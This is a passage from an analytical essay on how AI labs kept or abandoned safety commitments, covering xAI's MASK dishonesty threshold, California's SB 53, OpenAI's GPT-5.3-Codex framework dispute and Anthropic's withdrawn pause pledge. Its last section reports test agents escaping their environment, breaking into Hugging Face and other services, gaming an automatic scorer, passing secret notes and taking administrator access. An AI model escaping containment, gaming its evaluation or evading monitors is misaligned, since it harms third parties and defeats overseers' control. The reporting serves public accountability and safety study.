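In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, about six weeks after the model's release. xAI eventually published the missing documents, but it did not respond quickly to either the Midas Project's post in May or the Fortune article in July.

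### The 50% rule

The finished framework had an unusually exact rule that xAI would deploy a model only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs. The tester records the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. An answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer contradicts them. On a test of 1,000 questions, 500 lies would be enough to block a release.

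Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for its new coding model. xAI suggested that this might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer any request that does not show clear intent to do something prohibited. It added that the result did not "pose serious concerns", because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The card does not mention the 50% rule.

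Gallagher describes this as an argument that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. xAI did not make that argument in the card, and its framework does not exempt coding models. Elsewhere in the card, xAI said it had run most of its usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control of a model may be greater in coding, where the model acts on its own, than in conversation.

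On the plain wording of the rule, the watchdogs were right that xAI had broken it. The framework did say that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", and xAI could have argued that a useful coding tool was such a case. But in the card it neither cited this clause nor weighed any benefits against the score.

AI Lab Watch spotted the violation, and The Information reported it the week California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". That is fair in that xAI did not acknowledge the breach, but xAI had itself published the score that showed it. A critic would have had to run the test if xAI had left the score out, and there would have been no violation to find if xAI had never set a number. This kind of tracking is therefore hardest on companies that make precise promises and publish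 their results.

xAI's next models met the rule, though at first only just. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, had a dishonesty rate of 49% when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it did not, according to The Decoder. Both were worse than Grok 4's 43%. (Gallagher mistakenly gives 49% as the model's honesty rate.) With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three percentage points, so 49% is hardly distinguishable from a failure.

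xAI (2025) kept the rule in a December revision of the framework, written to comply with SB 53. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the rate was down to 27%, which xAI thought might reflect better instruction-following. But it had used a modified version of MASK without explaining the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from the model.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has neither the 50% rule nor any other numerical threshold. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". It still tests for dishonesty, but no published limit now applies to how often a model may lie. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both have a section on a test called "MASK-Rectified", and xAI corrected some of the Grok 4.6 results five days after publishing them.

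Publicity is probably not the main reason for this change, although it looks like defensive silence. xAI kept the number for nine months after The Information's article, including in the first revision. By June 2026, SB 53 had made breaking a published framework a legal matter, so an exact promise was riskier. Much of the new document also uses the terms of the European code of practice.

Losing the rule may not have reduced safety much. AI Lab Watch had argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. A model can tell the truth under pressure in a conversation and still act dangerously. Holding a company to a rule does not help much if the rule measures the wrong thing, even when watchdogs succeed in doing so.

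The table lists the main disputes. The delay runs from the model's release or, for xAI's framework, from the company's own deadline.

| Promise | Exposure | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: report on major models | Nolan and Kahn, April 2025 | Short card, then a detailed one | 22 days, then 34 |
| Google: explain the role of outside testers | Nolan and Kahn, then parliamentarians | Named some testers | About 5 months |
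| Google: evaluate again after a major update | Midas Project, February 2026 | Two successive answers, then a card for a new model | 7 days |
| xAI: finished framework | Midas Project, May 2025 | Published it | 102 days |
| xAI: openness about Grok 4's risks | Fortune, July 2025 | Published a model card | About 6 weeks |
| xAI: dishonesty rate below 50% | AI Lab Watch, September 2025 | Kept the rule, then dropped it | About 10 months until it was gone |

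Google and xAI could settle most of these complaints by publishing information, usually about work they had already done or had to do anyway. But xAI would have had to withdraw or retrain a product to fix its breach of the 50% rule.

### Scoring many promises at once

A watchdog that looks for individual breaches will miss companies that do very little without breaking a promise. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the 2023 commitments, Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most of them, often weakly. For example, companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws in their systems, but the wording was so loose that a reward scheme could exclude many flaws in the models themselves and still arguably comply.

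*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on these commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the text's own words, and looked for evidence on each from 16 companies. A company scored one on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

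These figures measure what companies disclosed, not how safe they were. Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had published themselves. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, while one with weaker protection could score full marks by describing it well. Companies have sensible reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the 16 companies also develop few models of their own. The 17% average therefore shows that the public cannot check this promise, but not how many companies broke it.

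A good score did not guarantee good conduct afterwards, either. Google was among the six highest-scoring companies when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Less than three months later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

The study also found that when more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, the White House changed their scope from models more powerful than the industry's best, as in the July text, to models more powerful than the company's own best. OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 fits the later wording well, since the company already had better models.

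### Did scoring improve anything?

Wang and colleagues scored each company once, so their study cannot show whether any company improved in response. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has graded companies repeatedly. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition.

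| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | – | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions of the index, one improved and four got worse. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. All four had appeared in the previous edition, so the prospect of another public grade did not stop them.

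The changes in grade are only a rough guide to changes in conduct. The new edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, which could have lowered a company's grade even if its practices had not changed. The grades also depend on the judgement of reviewers, several of whom are prominent critics of the industry's approach to extreme risks. The index includes some tests of the models, but according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the grades rest largely on public documents and what companies report. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

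Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved after being scored. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so Meta might have done the same without being graded.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that five of the nine companies had completed it, after almost no interest at first. This suggests that some companies care about their grades. But answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its grade slightly just by responding. The four companies that did not reply, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all had grades of D− or below.

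The Gender Shades audit reported far fewer numbers but had a clearer effect, and customers could use its error rates to choose between products. Customers can learn little from an overall grade of D+ about whether Meta's model will work for them, and a company can raise its grade in many ways that do not make its models safer.

Disclosure itself has improved more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It found moderate progress by the leading organisations in reporting incidents and violations of their policies, but only limited progress by the rest. The public still did not know how common serious incidents were.

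Wang and colleagues suggest that each company should publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it has done to meet each part. Watchdogs would then know when a report was overdue, and might be able to tell whether the company had changed anything because of its commitment or had only promised what it was already doing.

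## Frameworks under California law: GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's rewritten policy

No AI safety law required Google to publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro report on time, or xAI to follow its 50% rule in August 2025. California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, and a large developer can now owe a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. Within six weeks, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous clause. The same month, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards were not ready.

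### What SB 53 adds to a promise

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident by helping someone make a weapon such as a pathogen, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

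The company decides what the framework promises. The law lists ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessors and the security of model weights, and the company must describe its approach to each, but it does not have to adopt any particular threshold or safeguard. It must then keep its promises, so it has to stop at a certain level of capability if it promised to stop, but not if it promised only to weigh the risks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

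SB 53 also forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks either. The ban exempts statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless claim is not exempt.

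The good-faith exception covers only statements. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" owes a penalty under a separate provision, which has no such exception. A company that honestly and reasonably misread its framework could therefore escape a penalty for saying it had complied and still owe one for not complying.

The law also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The White House and Seoul texts left this timing open. If Google published as late as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would now have to argue that opening a model to the public was not deployment.

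Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a watchdog can complain but cannot sue under these provisions. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation in September 2025, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They added the good-faith exception at the same time. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in about half an hour, so even if a court found ten violations, the maximum penalties would be a small expense. A lawsuit could harm a developer more in other ways, because it would let the state demand internal documents, as the states suing Meta did.

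SB 53 does less to raise the chance that anyone discovers a breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the attorney general's own suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, describing a system in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. But they also say California still has to decide how much detail frameworks must contain. If a commitment is too vague, a regulator can't check whether the company has kept it.

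### The clause and the system card

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model this rating. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rates "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model could remove such bottlenecks.

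OpenAI took several steps to stop people from using the model for attacks. It monitored their requests and, according to Fortune (2026), withheld full API access, which would have let customers run the model automatically at scale. The Midas Project complained about a different danger, that the model might act against OpenAI while its staff were using it. A model that is good at hacking could be better at escaping its sandbox or disabling the software that monitors it. OpenAI calls protections against this danger "misalignment safeguards."

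The table sets OpenAI's framework beside its report on the model.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating | High if the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Treated as High, because OpenAI "cannot rule out" the capability |
| Misalignment safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale | Monitoring after the event, not in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" |
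| Long-range autonomy | Appears in the description of the risk, but not in the list of required safeguards | Safeguards required only if the hacking capability occurs "in conjunction with" it |
| Tests of long-range autonomy | – | No "robust evaluations", so OpenAI relied on substitutes |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a serious cyberattack would require, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the wording could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for every model rated High for cybersecurity, but that it had meant only those that also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

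### Was the wording ambiguous?

The layout of the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The requirement appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", next to a column that describes the risks. The only listed risk that misalignment safeguards would address is that a model might get past OpenAI's controls, and the description of that risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". One could argue that a model that cannot act alone for long does not pose that risk and so does not need the safeguard.

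However, the requirement does not mention autonomy. It does include another condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale, so its drafters put conditions in that column when they wanted them. The framework also covers long-range autonomy in a separate table, where OpenAI would require a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has this ability and rates High in any tracked category, including cybersecurity. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add very little.

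The plain wording therefore favours the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published in April 2025, well before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the things that a High cybersecurity rating triggers, and added "probably". OpenAI's claim of ambiguity is weak, but the company did not invent the ambiguity to excuse this release.

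Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed good grounds for thinking that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already ranked first on benchmarks of autonomous work. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model early, found that the model was still making meaningful progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. This finding casts some doubt on OpenAI's conclusion, though it does not show that the model could plan and complete an attack alone, and the card does not describe how much help the testers gave.

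OpenAI was also much more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It assumed that the model might have the hacking capability because it could not rule that out. OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy with any robust test either, yet it treated the model as lacking that capability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, its own reading would have required the safeguards.

None of this shows that the model did anything dangerous. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But OpenAI reviewed the model's work afterwards, so the monitoring could reveal sabotage but not prevent it.

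Under SB 53, OpenAI made it harder to argue that it had claimed compliance in bad faith by publishing its reading of its framework and the weakness of its tests, but a court that preferred the Midas Project's reading could still find that OpenAI had failed to comply with the framework, regardless of what OpenAI believed. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. OpenAI instead clarified it in the report on the first model the rule affected.

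### What the attorney general and OpenAI did next

In February, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August, but it concerned the Hugging Face intrusion that OpenAI had disclosed the month before. He subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That week he also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

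On 15 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also calls the company a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The allegation about safeguards resembles what the Midas Project said in February about safeguards for internal use. But the Attorney General's announcement presents the case as one about cybersecurity incidents, and it is unclear whether Bonta will seek a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

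The February allegation may have contributed to later scrutiny of OpenAI. When the Hugging Face intrusion became public, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, and it mentioned the earlier dispute. But the attorney general announced no steps until after the intrusion, about six months after a watchdog had pointed to a missing safeguard.

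OpenAI, meanwhile, changed which document the law applied to. On 28 May it published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The new framework describes the old High level of hacking capability in almost the same words but calls it "Tier 2". It does not attach the disputed requirement, or any other list of safeguards, to that tier. Instead, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" and not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. The framework's tiers for loss of control mostly "remain exploratory", and its risk process covers models used only internally "in some cases". If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog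 would find it much harder to show that the company had broken its legal framework.

The old framework had loopholes, as Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued months before the dispute in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. For example, an internal safety group recommends safeguards under that framework, but OpenAI's leaders may reject its recommendations. Still, the framework's sentence about misalignment safeguards was specific enough for outsiders to compare with the system card, and the Midas Project based its case on that comparison.

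The complaint was probably not the main reason for the new framework. OpenAI also wrote it to satisfy the European code of practice, which uses different terms from the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary policies before anyone accused OpenAI.

### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Anthropic supported SB 53 while the legislature was considering it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy consisted largely of promises to put a certain safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, shortly before the law took effect. The Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, according to Kira Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*.

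Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner than the voluntary policy. She writes that it defines levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it is so easy to follow.

One argument for having two documents is that a voluntary policy can include experimental ideas and ambitious targets that the company expects to revise. If missing a target could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would remove many of them, and the public would learn less about what the company was trying to do. OpenAI made a similar point about its Preparedness Framework, saying it was partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks. If Anthropic had published only one document, it might have been as thin as its compliance framework.

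But the law then has the least effect on the promises that matter most. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a penalty for selective claims can make a company go silent. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish something on all ten subjects, but the developer can still reduce its legal risk by being vague. Kira Nolan reports that Google DeepMind had published no separate compliance document by the time OpenAI released its own. If Google's one framework also serves as its compliance document, Google takes on more legal risk with every specific promise in it.

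SB 53 partly covers the voluntary policies, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic claimed to be following a safeguard in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and knew that it was not, the attorney general could sue over that claim. But Anthropic could stop following the safeguard and say so without breaking the law, unless its compliance framework also required it.

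### Removing the promise to pause

Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It made the change before it had to either keep the commitment or publicly break it. Nobody had shown that Anthropic had broken the commitment, so the change was not a response to exposure, unlike OpenAI's release of its former employees.

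Holden Karnofsky's main reason, as Gallagher relays it, was that the old policy made honest assessment harder. When tests of a new model are inconclusive, assessors can easily say that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability if the only consequence is another month of security work. If a cautious rating would instead trigger a pause that lets every competitor pull ahead, they have a powerful reason to find the evidence reassuring, and they can do so without lying because inconclusive results leave room for judgement.

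The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits Karnofsky's argument rather well. OpenAI gave the cautious answer on hacking, where it had safeguards against misuse ready, and the convenient answer on long-range autonomy, where it had admitted that its monitoring fell short. An outsider looking for the effect he describes would expect this pattern, though it does not show that the missing safeguards influenced OpenAI's judgement.

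Karnofsky's argument is at least as good a reason to give the assessment to an outside body as to drop the promise to pause. Such a body, with access to the models, would have less to lose from an alarming result, and Anthropic could have kept the promise. But as Gallagher notes, no independent body exists to settle disputes over compliance before a release. Anthropic could not have created a credible one quickly, and evaluators who depend on a developer for money or access would face some of the same pressure as the developer.

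Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a different reason. He told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, less careful companies would still release models as dangerous as the one it held back, perhaps a few months later. Anthropic would meanwhile lose revenue, staff and influence over the industry. On this view, keeping the promise could have made the world less safe.

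The argument depends on how competitors would respond. If a pause by a leading developer alarmed governments or gave rivals' employees a reason to demand a pause too, it might achieve much more than a delay. Nobody knows whether it would, because no company has tested this under this kind of promise. Anthropic already had rivals when it first made the commitment, and a promise to pause only when pausing would do the company little harm would have been worth little. If Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did too, it should have written that condition into the policy at the start.

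Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a developer whose safety promises reduced their returns, so even a company with sincere founders would come under pressure to behave like any other. Gallagher agrees with part of Kaplan's argument, in that she thinks the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. She concludes that governments should require more of every developer. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53 may be stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the right ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules, but does not think companies should write their own.

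### Honest withdrawal and lost commitment

A promise to pause tells people what a company intends to do and makes it embarrassing not to follow through. Withdrawing the promise can leave the public better informed but make a pause less likely. Suppose outsiders thought there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a dangerous model, when the real chance was 40%, and that withdrawing the promise lowers both figures to 10%. Outsiders are then no longer mistaken, and legislators who were relying on the promise know they need another plan, but the chance of a pause has fallen by 30 percentage points.

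The promise probably had some effect on what Anthropic would do, so withdrawing it was probably not purely a gain in honesty. In Karnofsky's account, staff felt pressure to avoid a finding, and they would have felt little if they had expected the company to ignore it. But the promise seems to have influenced the assessments too, when it should have influenced only the safeguards.

Withdrawing the pledge openly was still much better than keeping its wording and reinterpreting it when it became inconvenient. Employees and customers could object before the next dangerous model arrived, and Karnofsky and Kaplan gave reasons that critics could answer. The withdrawal does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Its grade in the Future of Life Institute's index stayed the same, even though the institute criticised the weakening of such pledges. Anthropic's experience would have done little to discourage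 a rival considering the same step.

Outsiders had less opportunity to object to OpenAI's narrower reading of the rule, because they learned of it on the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released. SB 53 would not have required more notice even if OpenAI had openly changed the rule. A developer that materially changes its SB 53 framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could change a rule, release a model the next day, and disclose the new rule four weeks later.

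## OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned what a model might do inside OpenAI's own systems. Five months later, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI publicly described the incident several times over the next five weeks, and its last account was far more damaging to the company than its first.

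The models were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

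The table shows when the main events happened and when the public first learned of them.

| Date | Event | First made public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity, and they let the test continue | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July |
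| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | OpenAI, 5 August |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices agents in its own systems, then links them to the break-in | Reuters, 24 July |

### The first announcement

The public first heard of the intrusion from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It said it did not know which model powered the agents and that it had told law enforcement.

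On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and that it had reduced their safeguards for the test. It called its findings preliminary. This was a serious admission, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the company's cooperation. But OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. When its staff contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials they had found, Hugging Face told them that its own investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed this exchange in its August technical report.

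OpenAI's announcement was misleading about how the company found out about the attack. Six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's monitoring picked up agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI learned that the two were connected only by talking to Hugging Face the next day. The announcement left out this embarrassing sequence and gave no dates. Straight after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, it said that OpenAI's "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI could defend that sentence word by word, since its staff did find something internally, but most readers would have concluded that the company had caught its models attacking Hugging Face.

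In July, OpenAI also wrote that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment". In August, it acknowledged that agents in its research environment had been reaching the internet without permission since late May. The July claim described the environment's design but was wrong about how it had worked. It was not necessarily dishonest, because whoever drafted it may not have known about the earlier failures.

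OpenAI's third claim was a judgement about motive, that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixed on finding a solution to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate passing answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that their cheating would look legitimate. OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary, which makes the mistake easier to excuse. But it made the claim one day after connecting the two events, and could not have examined nearly all the evidence by then.

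### What Reuters added

By 24 July, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had called for more details. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, posted a list of 13 things to look into, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

That day, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported the announcement's biggest omission, that OpenAI had realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, at least a week after the agent first tried to break out. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had called the FBI. Reuters' sources also said that an agent had earlier left notes explaining how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, and one said that monitoring systems had been disconnected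 in some earlier tests.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies". Reuters asked what they were and got no answer. In a statement to Fox Business (*OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*), the company referred to "speculative details circulating" about the incident.

OpenAI's August report confirms Reuters' main claim. In it, OpenAI says the agents first accessed the internet on 8 July and that it discovered the link twelve days later, on 20 July. Reuters got some details slightly wrong. It dated the escape to about 9 July, described a single agent when about 700 took part, and said the companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July, when OpenAI had written three days earlier to ask about its own data. OpenAI may have had these errors in mind. Correcting them would mostly have made the company look worse.

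A company risks little by denying a report without naming an error, because reporters have nothing to check. Readers who trust the company can still take the statement as a denial of the main claim. Volkswagen's denial in November 2015 was specific enough for regulators to disprove, and the company had to give it up within three weeks. OpenAI never had to retract its remark about inaccuracies, because nobody could show it was false.

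### Other companies' accounts

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts what the two companies published next. Hugging Face released a 23-page reconstruction of the intrusion on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post the next day.

OpenAI's most important addition was that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more during other tests. OpenAI did not name the services. Part of this was already becoming public. Hugging Face had mentioned a system hosted by another provider. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, a senior executive at Modal Labs, a cloud company, told Reuters on 28 July that the system belonged to one of Modal's customers. It is unclear whether Modal's disclosure prompted the update, because OpenAI had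 contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction and might have planned to publish that week anyway.

OpenAI already knew at least one of the new facts on 21 July, though it could reasonably say that its week-old investigation had turned up others. According to its technical report, staff found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July among files that agents had stored in someone's account at another company. The first announcement did not mention that account. OpenAI may have wanted to warn the owner first, but it could have said that other services were affected without naming them.

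OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On 21 July it had called this an "even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. A week later it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The correction suited OpenAI, which was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model. It also covered only the attack on Hugging Face. In August OpenAI disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The July statement was true, because that model had not attacked Hugging Face and was trained differently from Astra, but someone deciding whether to approve Astra would still have wanted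 to know about the incident.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

On 5 August OpenAI staff presented the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents' unusual activity had begun months before the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) relays the dates the speakers also gave for when OpenAI noticed the agents and when it linked them to Hugging Face. OpenAI thus confirmed Reuters' main point twelve days after complaining of inaccuracies.

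The technical report of 26 August confirmed it again in more detail and described warnings that OpenAI had missed. In late May, one team saw agents messaging each other and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal system, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, tightened its controls and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

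According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the report, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. If so, the company had information that these leaders needed but had not received. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" and said it was still reviewing how it handles such signals.

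OpenAI's report is the part of the episode that reflects best on the company. It disclosed the June alert, which nobody outside OpenAI had published. Reuters had reported warning signs only in general terms, so OpenAI could probably have left the alert out without anyone noticing for some time. Before Reuters published anything, OpenAI had promised to share its findings, and it did so within five weeks.

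The company also had practical reasons to be open. State officials had by then told it to keep its records on any earlier incidents, and a damaging document does more harm if a plaintiff finds it than if the company has already described it. Reuters reported that OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing, and a company is better off disclosing bad news before it sells shares. These pressures may explain why the August report was more candid than the July statement, but the extra month of investigation may also explain it.

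Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions the company had given the agents and contained less of the underlying technical evidence than Hugging Face's reconstruction.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

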